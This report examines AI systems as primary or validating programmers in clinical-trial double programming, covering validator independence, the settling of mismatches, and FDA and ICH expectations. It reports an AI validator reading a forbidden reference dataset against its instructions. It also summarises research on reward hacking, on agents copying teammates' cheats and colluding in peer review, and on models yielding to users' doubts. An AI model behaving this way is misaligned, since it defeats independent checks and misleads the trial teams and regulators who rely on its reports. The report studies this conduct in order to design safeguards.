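Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, showed 447 Microsoft engineers the same four pieces of code under different labels. A note that the author had used AI had no detectable effect on the engineers' ratings or on the number of comments they wrote, but they rated identical code higher when its author was supposedly senior. Almost all of the engineers used AI to write code themselves, so the result may not apply to a company that is new to AI. The study measured opinions rather than the number of bugs found.

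In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed code change. They accepted wrong changes more often when the code was complex, but whether the change was labelled as human-written or AI-written made no clear difference.

A label that says "written by AI" is therefore unlikely to make a validator more careful. People seem to relax when the work looks finished and the method sounds sensible, whoever did it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check an agent that looks up information on the web. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

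The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, much like the derivation plans in Yan and Zhang's framework. Twelve participants found errors faster with it. Their accuracy hardly changed, but twelve people are too few to rule out a benefit. When participants missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

### What helps reviewers

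More time seems to help. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but part of the difference may be the time they took to repair the code after finding the defect.

A recent failure may also keep people alert. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task immediately before it had an obvious failure, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but a company could easily test the idea by occasionally planting known errors in the work a reviewer checks. This would also show how often the reviewer catches them, though someone would have to remove the planted errors before release.

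Evidence that points directly to a conflict has the largest effect. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), 90 people with data-analysis duties rated an AI's statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Some statements were wrong because the analysis lacked a filter, which is the same kind of mistake as a missing dose condition. For example, a figure reported for people aged 45 to 70 covered all ages.

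| What participants saw | Average rating of wrong statements | Average rating of correct statements |
|---|---|---|
| Only the statement | 1.63 | 1.11 |
| The statement and the Python code | 0.03 | 2.40 |
| The statement and the steps of the analysis, with any conflict highlighted | −2.17 | 2.79 |

The code made people doubt the incorrect statements, but on average not enough to reject them. Only three of the 30 people in that group called themselves advanced or expert programmers, so trial programmers would probably get more from the code. The highlighting was correct every time, so the experiment shows that people act on a correct warning, but not what they do when the checker misses an error and highlights nothing.

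Clearer presentation had a smaller effect in the study by Virk and Liu. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price within a range but tested only one price. Five of ten participants noticed this when the account was ordinary text, and eight of nine did when it had clearly separated steps. The new format made little difference to whether participants noticed most of the other flaws.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people finish their own review before they see the AI's. This takes extra time, but it preserves the variety of a purely human review, in which different people comment on different lines. Their recommendation applies the reasoning behind blind validation to code review.

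### Two industry alternatives to full reprogramming

According to SAS's announcement, the agent that SGS and SAS are developing would review code against the SAP and correct the mistakes it finds. The companies also want it to generate the data definition file for the submission.

An agent that corrects a program becomes one of its authors, so someone else would have to validate the corrections. The agent would also need the specification, which contains the derivation rules that the SAP leaves out. The announcement gives no detection rates.

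*From Automation to Audit-Readiness*, a paper by Maripally from the research company Cytel, describes a framework called atlas that reduces the amount of code anyone has to write or review. The mock-up of each table contains machine-readable instructions in a CDISC format, the Analysis Results Standard. Atlas uses these instructions to select existing SAS macros, fill in their settings and produce a complete program for the table. Maripally discusses language models as assistants for first drafts but does not describe them as part of atlas.

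With such a framework, a team can validate each macro thoroughly once and then concentrate on the settings for each table. Settings are easier to review than a long program, but a wrong setting can still produce a well-formatted table for the wrong population. An error in a macro would affect every table that uses it, so it makes sense to reserve full double programming for the macros.

Like the PHUSE group, Maripally would reserve full double programming for high-risk outputs. Medium-risk outputs would get peer review with automated tests. In the slides, Maripally proposes only automated tests for low-risk outputs. Neither the paper nor the slides give detection rates for atlas or for this reduced checking.

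## Keeping the validator independent and settling mismatches

A second program is a useful check only if the validating programmer works without seeing the primary programmer's answers. When the outputs differ, someone has to decide which value to keep, and a wrong choice leaves an error in the results even though the comparison detected it.

### How a validator loses independence

In the zero-dose example, the validating program returns the correct start date, 10 March, and the primary program returns 3 March. The validating programmer sees that the primary value is the date of the first exposure record, deletes the dose condition and gets a match. The tracker now lists the issue as resolved, and the wrong date goes into the submission. Finnemeyer and Phares describe this reverse-engineering as double programming at its worst.

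The two programmers can also lose their independence before they compare results. Case and Huang (2024), in *Quality Assurance within Statistical Programming*, point out that a study team works together every day and may miss problems in its own discussions of how a derivation should work. They also advise against writing derivation rules in the specification as SAS code, because anyone can copy the code and then all the results agree. AI makes it more tempting to write rules this way, since a specification that reads like code helps a language model produce a good first draft. At GSK, the primary programmer may amend the specification while working on the AI's draft. If nobody else approves the change, the validating programmer receives the primary programmer's interpretation as if it were the rule.

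In *Probability of Undetectable Error in Independent Dual Programming Validation*, Zheng traces most undetectable errors to algorithms and data-handling conventions, and concludes that the validating programmer has to understand the SAP, the protocol and the data-collection forms independently. A validator who asks the primary programmer what a rule means is no longer interpreting it independently, even if they never see the primary programmer's code.

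An AI validator faces all of this and two further risks. If it has access to the study folder, it can open the primary dataset whenever it lacks information. Its operator may also tell it to revise its program until the comparison shows no mismatches, which in effect tells it to reverse-engineer the primary output. Pasting the list of mismatches into the conversation has much the same effect, because the list contains the primary values.

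### The site-pooling rule in the Merck test

Yan and Zhang report a case of the first kind. The specification did not state how small a trial site had to be before it was pooled with others in the ADSL variable SITEGR1, and Claude's plan flagged the gap. Claude then wrote a program that read the reference ADSL, which stood in for the primary output in this test, and inferred the pooling rule from it, although the prompt forbade any reference to the primary programmer's code or outputs.

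An automatic code review tool that Yan and Zhang had built found the problem. It checks programs against 22 rules without running them, and one rule looks for validating programs that use the reference data. The tool raised 207 findings in about 850 lines of code, and this was the only one it rated as high severity. Most of the others were about issues such as overlong functions. Another 36 were about values written directly into the code, and most of those were false alarms about section numbers of the specification. Without the severity ratings, a reviewer could easily have missed the validation problem among the other findings.

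Yan and Zhang note that their access controls would have blocked the file in live use. Such controls are the right remedy, because the written prohibition failed where the specification was incomplete. Validators have the most reason to look at the primary output when they find a gap like that, and those gaps are also what the team most needs to hear about.

The code check has a gap too, because it only detects programs that read the forbidden file. It would have missed an agent that looked at the file while working and then typed the threshold into its program as a plain number.

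### Agents that game their checks

Claude's program broke a written rule for one variable in one test. Larger experiments have measured how often AI agents break rules to pass a check, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions were to report such a problem and not to write code just to get past the test. In double programming, a validator is in the same position whenever the primary value is wrong, because a correct validating program fails the comparison and only one that repeats the error passes.

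Of the agents that worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In a further experiment, adding one sentence to tell agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 agents that were not told this. A trial programmer might well write something similar, such as "the task is finished when the comparison shows no differences".

Examples had an even stronger effect. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated. The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

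A Google DeepMind study found similar behaviour in a more open setting, where 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems under instructions not to cheat (Kumari, 2026, *Can AI agents police each other?*). One agent discovered a weakness in the automatic proof checker, and other agents could study the trick because the system added accepted proofs to a shared library. About 14% of the agents cheated and roughly a quarter raised the alarm (Constantin, 2026, *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*). In research from Stanford and Georgia Tech, agents that checked each other in pairs often approved a partner's work without the evidence the rules required, according to *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

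These percentages do not apply to trial programming. Vaid used self-contained coding problems, planted the first cheat in most experiments and ran about 80% of the agents on a single OpenAI model. No one has shown that agents pick up ordinary mistakes, such as a forgotten dose condition, the way they picked up cheats.

The situation does carry over. Vaid's agents could read the answer that the faulty test expected, and a validator that can read the primary output could just as easily reproduce it. A blind validator can't fit its program to values it has never seen, however it responds to pressure. Withholding the values therefore protects better than telling the AI to be honest.

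An AI that games its checks is also more dangerous as the validator than as the primary programmer. If an AI primary programmer fills in blank dates so that an automatic test for missing values passes, for example, a human who programs the dataset blind will get different dates, and the comparison will show the mismatch. If an AI validator games the comparison itself, it hides the human's errors, and no later step in double programming would reveal them. Companies that use AI as the validator therefore need stricter access controls than those that use it as the primary programmer.

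### Safeguards

Five measures cover most of these routes:

- Separate credentials: the AI validator runs in its own session and under its own account, which can read the specification, the SAP and the SDTM data. Cytel's *How to ensure independence of QC in statistical programming* recommends the equivalent for people, with separate folders for the two programmers and documented access control.
- Blocked files: the system, not the prompt, keeps the primary program, its log and its output out of reach.
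- A frozen first version: the validating programmer saves the program and its output with a time stamp before anyone runs the comparison. Later versions go on record as revisions, so the team can see what changed after the primary values became known.
- Logs: Yan and Zhang's framework records every input and output of the AI and the version of the model. Johnson & Johnson's drafting tool, as Rothe and colleagues describe it, records each call to an outside tool with the user, the time, the settings and a summary of the response. Such a log could show that an agent had opened a file, even if its program never mentions it.
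- A different model, if AI systems write both programs, since two copies of one model share too many errors.

Listing what the validator may open is safer than listing what it may not. In a harmless example, Rothe and colleagues told a coding agent not to use the internet to answer a question about an R package. The agent complied but searched a local store of documents, which the instruction didn't cover. It relied on its training alone only after they had ruled out that store as well.

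Sessions need to be kept separate, as well as files. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The rate fell from 70% to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Starting a new session for each dataset takes almost no effort.

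The comparison can also reveal the primary analyst's values to the validating programmer, because its report normally prints both sets side by side. A separate account could run the comparison and show the programmer only which variable and which participants differ. The programmer would then reread the rule before seeing the primary analyst's values.

Isolation prevents useful discussion between the two sides. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) found that the greatest value of independent verification was in the exchange between developers and verifiers, and warned against judging it only by the number of discrepancies. Freezing the first version allows for both isolation and discussion, because the two sides work apart until each has committed to an answer and talk afterward.

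None of these measures helps against errors that both programmers make independently. For pivotal trials, Case and Huang of Vertex recommend a third programmer from outside the study team, who produces the tables from the raw data without using the team's SDTM or ADaM datasets. This person begins only after the study's outputs have passed ordinary validation at least once, so any difference is one that double programming missed or introduced. Case and Huang do not report how many such differences they have found. An AI could plausibly take on this third role, adding a check without replacing a person.

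### How settlement makes the order matter

If the isolation holds, the human and the AI in the invented example share 3 errors. Of their 44 mismatches, the human is wrong in 17 and the AI in 27.

A team that settled every mismatch correctly would be left with the 3 shared errors. Real teams can go wrong in two ways. Let *r* be the chance that they keep a wrong primary value after a mismatch, and *t* the chance that they change a right primary value to the validator's wrong one. The expected number of errors in the submission is then:

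- with the human as primary programmer, 3 + 17*r* + 27*t*
- with the AI as primary programmer, 3 + 27*r* + 17*t*

The coefficients swap because *r* applies to the primary programmer's errors and *t* to the validator's. The two lines differ by 10 × (*r* − *t*), so the order doesn't matter if the two chances are equal, and matters more the further apart they are.

| How the team settles mismatches | Errors left, human primary | Errors left, AI primary |
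|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 3 | 3 |
| Leans towards the primary (*r* = 10%, *t* = 2%) | 5.24 | 6.04 |
| Leans towards the validator (*r* = 2%, *t* = 10%) | 6.04 | 5.24 |
| Always keeps the primary value | 20 | 30 |
| Always takes the validator's value | 30 | 20 |
| Always believes the AI | 30 | 30 |
| Always believes the human | 20 | 20 |

A team that tends to defer to the primary program should give that role to whoever makes fewer errors, which in this example is the human. A team that tends to defer to the validator should make the human the validator instead. If the AI made fewer errors than the human, these assignments would be reversed. A team that always believes the AI ends up with all 30 of the AI's errors, whichever role it has.

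For moderate habits, the orders differ by less than one error in 1,000 derivations. Settling mismatches well matters far more than choosing the order, since the first row differs from the last four by 17 or 27 errors.

Nobody seems to have published values of *r* or *t*. Both probably depend on how many false alarms the validator raises. If the AI erred as often as Claude did in the Merck test, about 200 mismatches would be false alarms caused by the AI's mistakes. With a human as primary and *r* at 10%, validation would remove about 15 of the human's errors. But if the team accepted the AI's wrong result in 8% of the false alarms, it would introduce 16 new errors, and the submission would be slightly worse than with no validation. With only 27 false alarms, the team would have to accept the wrong result in more than half of them to introduce that many errors.

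Mismatches are also harder to settle because an AI may change its answer when questioned. The agent that gave Rothe and colleagues an outdated version number corrected itself as soon as the user asked whether it was certain. Vaid mentions earlier research in which language models tended to agree with their users' views. So if a person asks the AI "Are you sure?" about a mismatch, it may concede for reasons that have little to do with the specification. It is better to ask which passage of the specification supports the value.

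One way to keep the choice of primary analyst from affecting the result is to hide it from whoever settles the mismatch. If that person sees the two values in random order, without knowing which came from the primary program or which from the AI, neither fact can sway the decision. If they choose wrongly 5% of the time, the expected result is 3 + 44 × 0.05, or 5.2 errors, whoever was primary. Blinding won't always work, because AI-written code can be easy to recognise, but the values alone are often enough to start with.

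### A settlement rule for both orders

Existing advice for human pairs provides most of what a rule needs. Cytel's guidance is that validating programmers investigate the reason for each discrepancy, discuss it with the primary programmer and propose solutions. It adds that auditors look for evidence that statisticians took part. Case and Huang keep a tracker of issues and resolutions, and refer problems to the statistician when necessary. For a pair that includes an AI, the procedure could run as follows:

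1. The programmers sort out purely formal differences, such as capitalisation or rounding, and record them. Everything else goes to the trial's statistician as two unlabelled values, with one case for each rule and not one for each record.
2. The statistician finds the passage in the specification that decides the case and cites it. Both values may turn out to be wrong.
3. If no passage decides it, the statistician settles the question from the SAP and the protocol and amends the specification.
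4. Whoever departed from the rule corrects their own program from the specification, without copying from the other program. A person responsible for the AI's program checks that this happened.
5. The team reruns the whole comparison and records the cause: an error in the primary program, an error in the validating program, an unclear specification or a problem in the data.

Neither value is accepted, and the output is not released, until someone cites or writes a rule. People who trust human programmers more can accept this because an AI's value never replaces a person's without a written reason. The same requirement protects those who trust the AI more, since a senior programmer can't override its value just by insisting.

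The recorded causes are more useful than the number of mismatches. Zheng proposes estimating the hidden errors from that number, because more mismatches probably mean more hidden errors. The formula assumes that the two programmers err independently. In the invented example, it gives at most about 0.5 hidden errors for the human and the AI, with 44 mismatches, and about 0.15 for two copies of the AI, with 24 mismatches. The actual numbers of hidden errors are 3 and 18, so the estimate is too low for both pairs and makes the worse pair look safer.

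A company can use the same records to check whether its teams favor the primary or the validating programmer when settling mismatches. A second statistician would settle a random sample of old mismatches again, working from the specification and without seeing the first decision. If the errors this finds are mostly primary values the team wrongly kept, the team has been deferring to the primary programmer, and the company can estimate *r* and *t* from its own trials.

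## What FDA's draft guidance asks of each arrangement

A company that uses AI as the primary or the validating programmer may have to justify that choice to a regulator. In the United States, the closest thing to instructions is FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025). It contains a method for rating the risk of using an AI model, but no rule on who should write an analysis and who should check it. The rating depends partly on how much other evidence supports the model's answer, and that amount differs between the pairings.

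The draft does not bind FDA or companies. A company may use another approach that satisfies the law, and the word "should" in the draft marks a recommendation. Kyle Dolinsky, a lawyer interviewed in *Navigating FDA's 2025 AI Guidance* (2025), a podcast from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, points out that some draft guidances never become final but that industry still reads them for signs of the agency's thinking.

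### Seven steps and two ratings

FDA recommends that a company take these steps:

1. Define the question of interest, which is the specific question, decision or concern that the model addresses.
2. Define the context of use. This covers the model's role, how the company will use its output, and whether other evidence will help answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan to establish the model's credibility, meaning trust in its performance that rests on evidence.
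5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use.

Model risk combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the AI's evidence counts relative to other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is the severity and probability of harm from a wrong decision. The company rates the two separately, and model risk rises with either. FDA took these ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices and illustrates them with two hypothetical drugs.

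Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so participants in earlier trials spent 24 hours under observation in hospital after dosing. For a new trial, the company wants to use an AI model to predict each participant's risk from laboratory values and other baseline data. Participants with a low predicted risk would go home. The model's influence is high because its prediction alone would determine who stays. The decision consequence is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment. Together, these make the model risk high.

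Drug B comes in multidose vials, and an AI system examines images of every vial to check the fill volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before releasing it. This separate check makes the model's influence low, so the model risk is medium.

The sampling lowers the AI's influence but does not change the consequence of a wrong decision. The example therefore suggests that a second check can reduce a high-consequence use to medium risk, but gives no reason to expect a lower rating.

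### Does the draft cover AI-written code?

In both examples, the model produces the answer for each participant or vial. The draft does not discuss an AI programmer, which writes code that SAS or R runs to produce the answer. FDA's experience may explain the gap. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a web page of FDA's drug centre, the draft drew on more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, and for most of that period language models could not write a usable trial program.

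The draft covers AI that produces information or data to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery. It also excludes operational uses, such as managing internal workflows or drafting a submission, if they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results.

AI-written code arguably falls outside this scope. The AI writes only the program, and ordinary software produces the data. Anyone can read and rerun the finished program without the AI. FDA says AI needs special care because training data may be unrepresentative, people may not understand how a model reached its conclusion, the accuracy of an output may be hard to quantify, and performance may change as new data come in. Most of these concerns do not apply to a finished SAS program, which a programmer can follow line by line. On this view,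 an AI that drafts code would be much like one that drafts the text of a submission, and the company's usual validation would deal with its mistakes.

The case for including the code is that drafting is outside the scope only if it does not affect the reliability of the results, and the code behind an efficacy table determines the results. In the eye-disease study, Claude's strict inequality removed 184 eyes from the analysis, even though ordinary software did the counting. FDA's list of ways to contact the agency also includes a programme for qualifying AI tools that, among other things, analyse clinical trial data. This suggests that FDA does not regard such analysis as mere office work, though the evidence is weak because qualifying a tool is a separate procedure.

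The case for including programs under the guidance is stronger when their results go into a submission. The argument for excluding them depends on validation removing the AI's errors. A company would have to show that it does, and the guidance's seven steps are a way to do so.

Whether the exclusion applies may still depend on the AI's role. Adding an AI's version of an output that two people have already programmed fits the exclusion fairly well, because it can hardly make the results less reliable as long as nobody accepts the AI's value without a reason. If the AI replaces the human validator, the company relies on it to find errors that a person used to look for, so the reliability of the results depends partly on the AI. An agent that also interprets the results is harder still to exclude. One of Claude's runs in the eye-disease study ended with an unsupported claim that one drug worked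 better, and a claim like that is itself information for a decision.

Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance*, reports that the drug industry's lobby group PhRMA, commenting on the draft, asked FDA to define "model" and to explain how it would evaluate systems that use several models or work with other software. Such systems would include a coding agent that runs SAS. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy noted in its comments that FDA's examples concern risk to patients, not to the information behind a regulatory decision. A wrong number in a table is the second kind of risk, because it affects patients only through the regulator's decision.

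In its notice announcing the draft, FDA repeats that sponsors (the companies responsible for the trials) should contact the agency early if they are unsure whether the guidance covers their use of AI.

### Rating an efficacy table and a minor listing

FDA has not rated any pairing of programmers. The ratings below are an independent application of its definitions, on the assumption that AI-written code is in scope, and an FDA reviewer could disagree with them. They cover two outputs: the table with a trial's primary efficacy result, and a listing of the conditions participants had before the trial.

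FDA asks that the question of interest be the specific question the model addresses. In the vial example, the question is whether the vials meet the volume specification, not whether Drug B is safe to use. For the table, it could be "What is the treatment effect on the primary outcome, analysed according to the SAP?" A broader question, such as whether the drug works, would make the AI look less influential, because the answer would also depend on other outcomes and perhaps on a second trial. For the listing, the question is which conditions each participant had.

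The context of use differs for each pairing. If the AI is the primary programmer, the company might state that the AI writes the program for the submitted table, that a person writes a second program without seeing the AI's program or its output, and that a statistician uses the specification to settle mismatches. If the AI is the validator, the company would state that a person writes the submitted program and that the AI's output serves only for comparison. Since the description must mention any other evidence, it should also say whether the human validator wrote a full program or only read the AI's code.

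Decision consequence is the same in every pairing, because FDA tells companies to rate it without regard to how they use the model. It is high for the table, since a wrong treatment effect could lead FDA to approve a drug that does not work or to keep a good one from patients. It is low for the medical-history listing, where a mistake would seldom change a decision.

That leaves model influence as the only rating that a company can change by assigning the roles differently:

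| Arrangement | Model influence | Risk for the efficacy table | Risk for the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | None | Draft does not apply | Draft does not apply |
| AI primary, human reprograms blind | Low to medium | Medium, possibly higher | Low |
| AI primary, human only reviews the code | High | High | Low to medium |
| Human primary, AI is the only validator | Low to medium | Medium, possibly higher | Low |
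| Two human programs, AI as an extra check | Very low | Medium at most | Low |
| AI writes both programs | High | High | Low to medium |

The rating for an AI primary with a blind human validator relies on the vial example, which is an imperfect comparison. Double programming is more thorough, because the second program recalculates every value, whereas the manufacturer measures only a sample of vials. But two programmers can misread a shared specification in the same way. For example, both can count a zero dose when they derive "date of first exposure", and their agreement then adds nothing to the evidence. The two vial checks also share a specification, but a limit in millilitres leaves little room for interpretation, and the person measures the volume from the vial itself, so a fault in the AI's image analysis can't affect the measurement.

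The human's program therefore lowers the AI's influence less when the human and the AI share more errors. In the invented example, the comparison misses 3 of the AI's 30 errors, which would support a rating near the low end. If it missed 10, a medium rating would be fairer. Since the real number is unknown, a company that claims low influence would do well to show at least that the validation was blind and that the human did not use AI.

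Review alone adds much less evidence. If a company's reviewers found no more than 39% of hidden defects, the share that people fixed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, it would be hard to argue that their review adds much to the AI's own evidence.

An AI validator has very little influence when it supplements two human programs, since it could remove at most the four errors the two humans share in the invented example. When it replaces the second human, the team relies on it to remove 17 of the primary programmer's 20 errors.

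The table gives this arrangement the same rating as an AI primary with a blind human validator because both produce the same evidence: one program by a person, one by an AI, and a comparison. FDA might still see more influence where the AI is the primary programmer, since the agency then receives the AI's values. It would have good reason to if the company's teams tend to keep the primary programmer's value after a mismatch.

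When two copies of one AI model write the two programs, the company should rate them as a single source, because they share 18 of 30 errors in the invented example. Rating each copy separately would be badly misleading, since the company could call each one's influence low on the grounds that the other program supports the result. FDA has not said how to treat such cases. ACRO (2025), the association of the contract research companies that run many trials, commented that the draft leaves open whether to assess the risk of each model or of several models together. It asked FDA to let companies choose and explain their choice. That would be reasonable for many systems, but here it would allow a company to rate the two copies separately.

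In another comment, CHPA (2025), which represents makers of over-the-counter medicines, asked FDA to clarify how to interpret model risk when AI informs a decision without determining it, and to provide a decision tree with examples of low, medium and high risk. CHPA's examples of such uses include data visualisation and internal quality monitoring. An efficacy table does not belong with them, even though FDA's reviewers weigh the whole application and no single table determines an approval. If that were enough to lower the risk, every analysis in a submission would count as low risk.

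### What a company can say about a commercial model

The rating decides how much evidence FDA may want in step 4. For some low-risk models, the agency may request only minimal information. For high-risk models, it may request everything on its list and more. The list mainly suits a model that a company has trained itself. Most of the systems that companies have tried as programmers are commercial language models such as Claude and ChatGPT, and for these a company can supply some items easily and others hardly at all:

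| Item in step 4 | What the company can supply |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | The specification, data structure, prompts and code |
| Architecture and parameters | What the developer has published, often only an outline |
| Training data | A general description at best |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | Usually nothing |
| Origin of a pre-trained model | The developer, the version and the dates of use |
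| Test data independent of the training data | Finished trials that have never been public |
| Performance, with confidence intervals | Results of the company's own tests |
| Performance of the human and the AI together | Results of tests with seeded errors |
| Repeatability | Results of repeated runs |
| Verification of the code | Validation records |
| Changes to the model | Version numbers and new test results, but few details of what changed |

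With an open-weight model, which a company can download and run itself, the company could report the architecture and parameters and could keep the model unchanged for years. The developer may still not disclose the training data.

Sponsors remain responsible for a model even when they don't own it. According to Al-Faruque, the biotechnology group BIO commented on the draft guidance that sponsors often neither own nor have complete access to the models they use, and asked FDA to find ways to obtain the information while protecting vendors' secrets. In Troutman Pepper Locke's podcast, Dolinsky says much of what FDA expects is "difficult if not impossible" with another company's product.

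CHPA asked what would count as sufficient disclosure for a vendor's model and suggested summaries of its development, training data and validation. ACRO wanted FDA to state that transparency means disclosing data, methods and the relation between inputs and outputs, and does not require explaining the model's inner workings. That would be a sensible standard for AI-written programs, because the code itself is open to inspection.

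A discussion paper that FDA's device centre published in August 2026 includes a proposal that could help. The paper covers medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In it, FDA acknowledges that many third-party models have limited transparency, as Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) explains that the proposal would allow developers of these models to send FDA information in confidence. FDA already has a similar arrangement for drugs, which lets the maker of a gel capsule disclose its recipe to the agency without sharing it with the drug company. The proposal covers only devices, and FDA has not committed to adopting it.

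The missing information matters less for a programming model than for the model in the monitoring example. A model that predicts a dangerous reaction may fail for patients unlike those in its training data, and a doctor can't tell this from the prediction. But a company can check an AI-written program on the trial's own data, whatever data the AI was trained on.

FDA wants the company to test the AI on data that the model has not seen. The public CDISC pilot study is therefore a doubtful choice, because the model may have been trained on it. FDA gives data from a different clinical trial as an example of independent test data. For a commercial model, that would have to be a trial whose data and programs have stayed inside the company.

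FDA also asks in the draft for a summary of how well the reference method performs. In trial programming, that method is usually double programming by two people, and a company would struggle to give an error rate for it.

One of the two kinds of measurement that fit FDA's list is agreement between the model's output and a reference, as in Yan and Zhang's test. FDA wants confidence intervals with all such figures. In that test, 20% of variables showed a difference. The 95% interval for that figure would be about 12% to 33%, if we treat the variables as independent.

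The other measurement is more relevant to the choice between pairings. When a person works with the model, FDA wants companies to evaluate how the human and the AI perform as a team, not just how the model performs. A test with seeded errors can do that. Suppose a company plants 30 realistic errors in AI-written programs and its human validators find 27. The detection rate is 90%, with an interval from 74% to 97%. If they find 180 of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%. FDA expects stricter criteria for high-risk models but sets no pass mark, so the company would have to propose and defend one.

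ACRO asked FDA for examples of human oversight that had worked in real submissions. Such examples would be useful because the draft does not explain how to measure a human-AI team or what the human has to do. A programmer who approves an AI's plan and one who writes a second program could both count as a human in the loop.

Changes in the model over time are a smaller problem for analysis code than for most uses of AI. The draft's advice on maintaining a model is mainly for continuing uses, such as manufacturing. A finished program stays the same when the developer updates the model that wrote it, and the company can run it on new data without using the model again. But the team may need a new program from the AI, for example if the specification changes between the interim and final analyses, and by then the old version of the model may be gone. CHPA asked FDA which changes to a model should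 lead to a new assessment. Until the agency answers, repeating the company's own test whenever the version changes would be a reasonable precaution.

### What to do if the evidence falls short

In step 7, a company or FDA may conclude that the evidence does not justify the use of the model. FDA lists several remedies, and most have a counterpart in double programming:

- Reducing the model's influence with other evidence: a person programs the output blind, where the company had planned only a review or a second AI program.
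- Testing more rigorously: the company seeds more errors, or uses several finished trials instead of one.
- Adding controls: the company blocks the validator's access to the primary output and has a statistician settle the mismatches.
- Changing the modelling approach: a different model writes the program.
- Revising or rejecting the context of use: a person becomes the primary programmer and the AI the validator, or the AI works only on listings.

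A company can use the remedies whether the AI or a person is the primary programmer, so it need not choose one arrangement for the whole trial. It could let an AI write the medical-history listing after a light review and have people program the efficacy table, with the AI as an extra validator.

FDA prefers to discuss the risk rating and the plan before the company carries it out. For a particular drug, this usually happens in a formal meeting with the agency. The company also has to agree with FDA on whether to submit the final report on the model's credibility or keep it ready for an inspection. Early discussion matters most when AI is the primary analyst for an efficacy table, because redoing that analysis after the trial has ended would be expensive and might delay the application.

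### Status in late 2026

The official comment period closed in April 2025, but FDA kept accepting comments, and Dolinsky counted 113 by that August. Commenters repeatedly asked for more examples, advice on third-party models, and guidance on generative AI, which the draft does not treat separately. In mid-2026, FDA's page for the guidance was still labeled "Draft" and "Not for implementation". Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* also called it a draft more than a year after the comment deadline. There has been no sign of a final version since.

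Staff changes may slow the work. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, have left, although the acting commissioner calls AI a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, the draft's named contact in the drug centre, now says it is unclear who leads the agency-wide efforts. Under an executive order, FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so a search for its newer documents needs both terms.

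FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), which the drug centre published in February, lists only new and revised drafts, so it does not show whether a final version of the draft guidance is coming. Its one item on AI was about manufacturing. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in July the centre added a planned guidance on software assurance for AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations. The planned guidance's title suggests that it could settle whether and how FDA's expectations apply to AI-written analysis code, but the centre is not obliged to publish it.

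## Rules on validation, sign-off and records

The FDA's draft guidance is not binding and may not cover AI-written programs. Older rules for clinical trials already apply to any program used to produce a reported result, whether a person or an AI wrote it. These rules largely let the sponsor choose the validation method, but they are stricter about records and responsibility.

### What the trial rules ask for

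The main text is the guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and the drug industry agree on common standards. It has a section on statistical programming and data analysis, in which ICH asks sponsors to:

- write an SAP that is consistent with the trial protocol
- carry out and document appropriate quality control of the programming and analysis
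- keep data transformations and derivations traceable
- define in advance who belongs in each analysis, and document the reason for every exclusion
- document and justify any departure from the planned analysis after unblinding, when the sponsor learns who received which treatment
- keep the programming records behind the reported results, including validation records, and make sure that each output has a time stamp, is safe from changes and leads back to its program.

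Claude's analysis in the eye-disease study, where a strict inequality removed 184 eyes, would have had trouble meeting the rule on exclusions. In a trial, the sponsor would need a documented reason for excluding each participant. Here there was none, because nobody had decided to exclude those eyes.

What counts as "appropriate" quality control depends on the risk. ICH wants sponsors to focus on the data that matter most, so a sponsor can have two programs written for the efficacy table and check a minor listing more lightly.

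ICH separately expects sponsors to validate a computerised system before use and to consider risk when deciding how to validate later changes, even if another company developed the system. A coding agent that reads trial data arguably counts as such a system. If so, the sponsor needs evidence that the agent is fit for this kind of work as well as evidence that a particular program is right, and double programming supplies only the latter.

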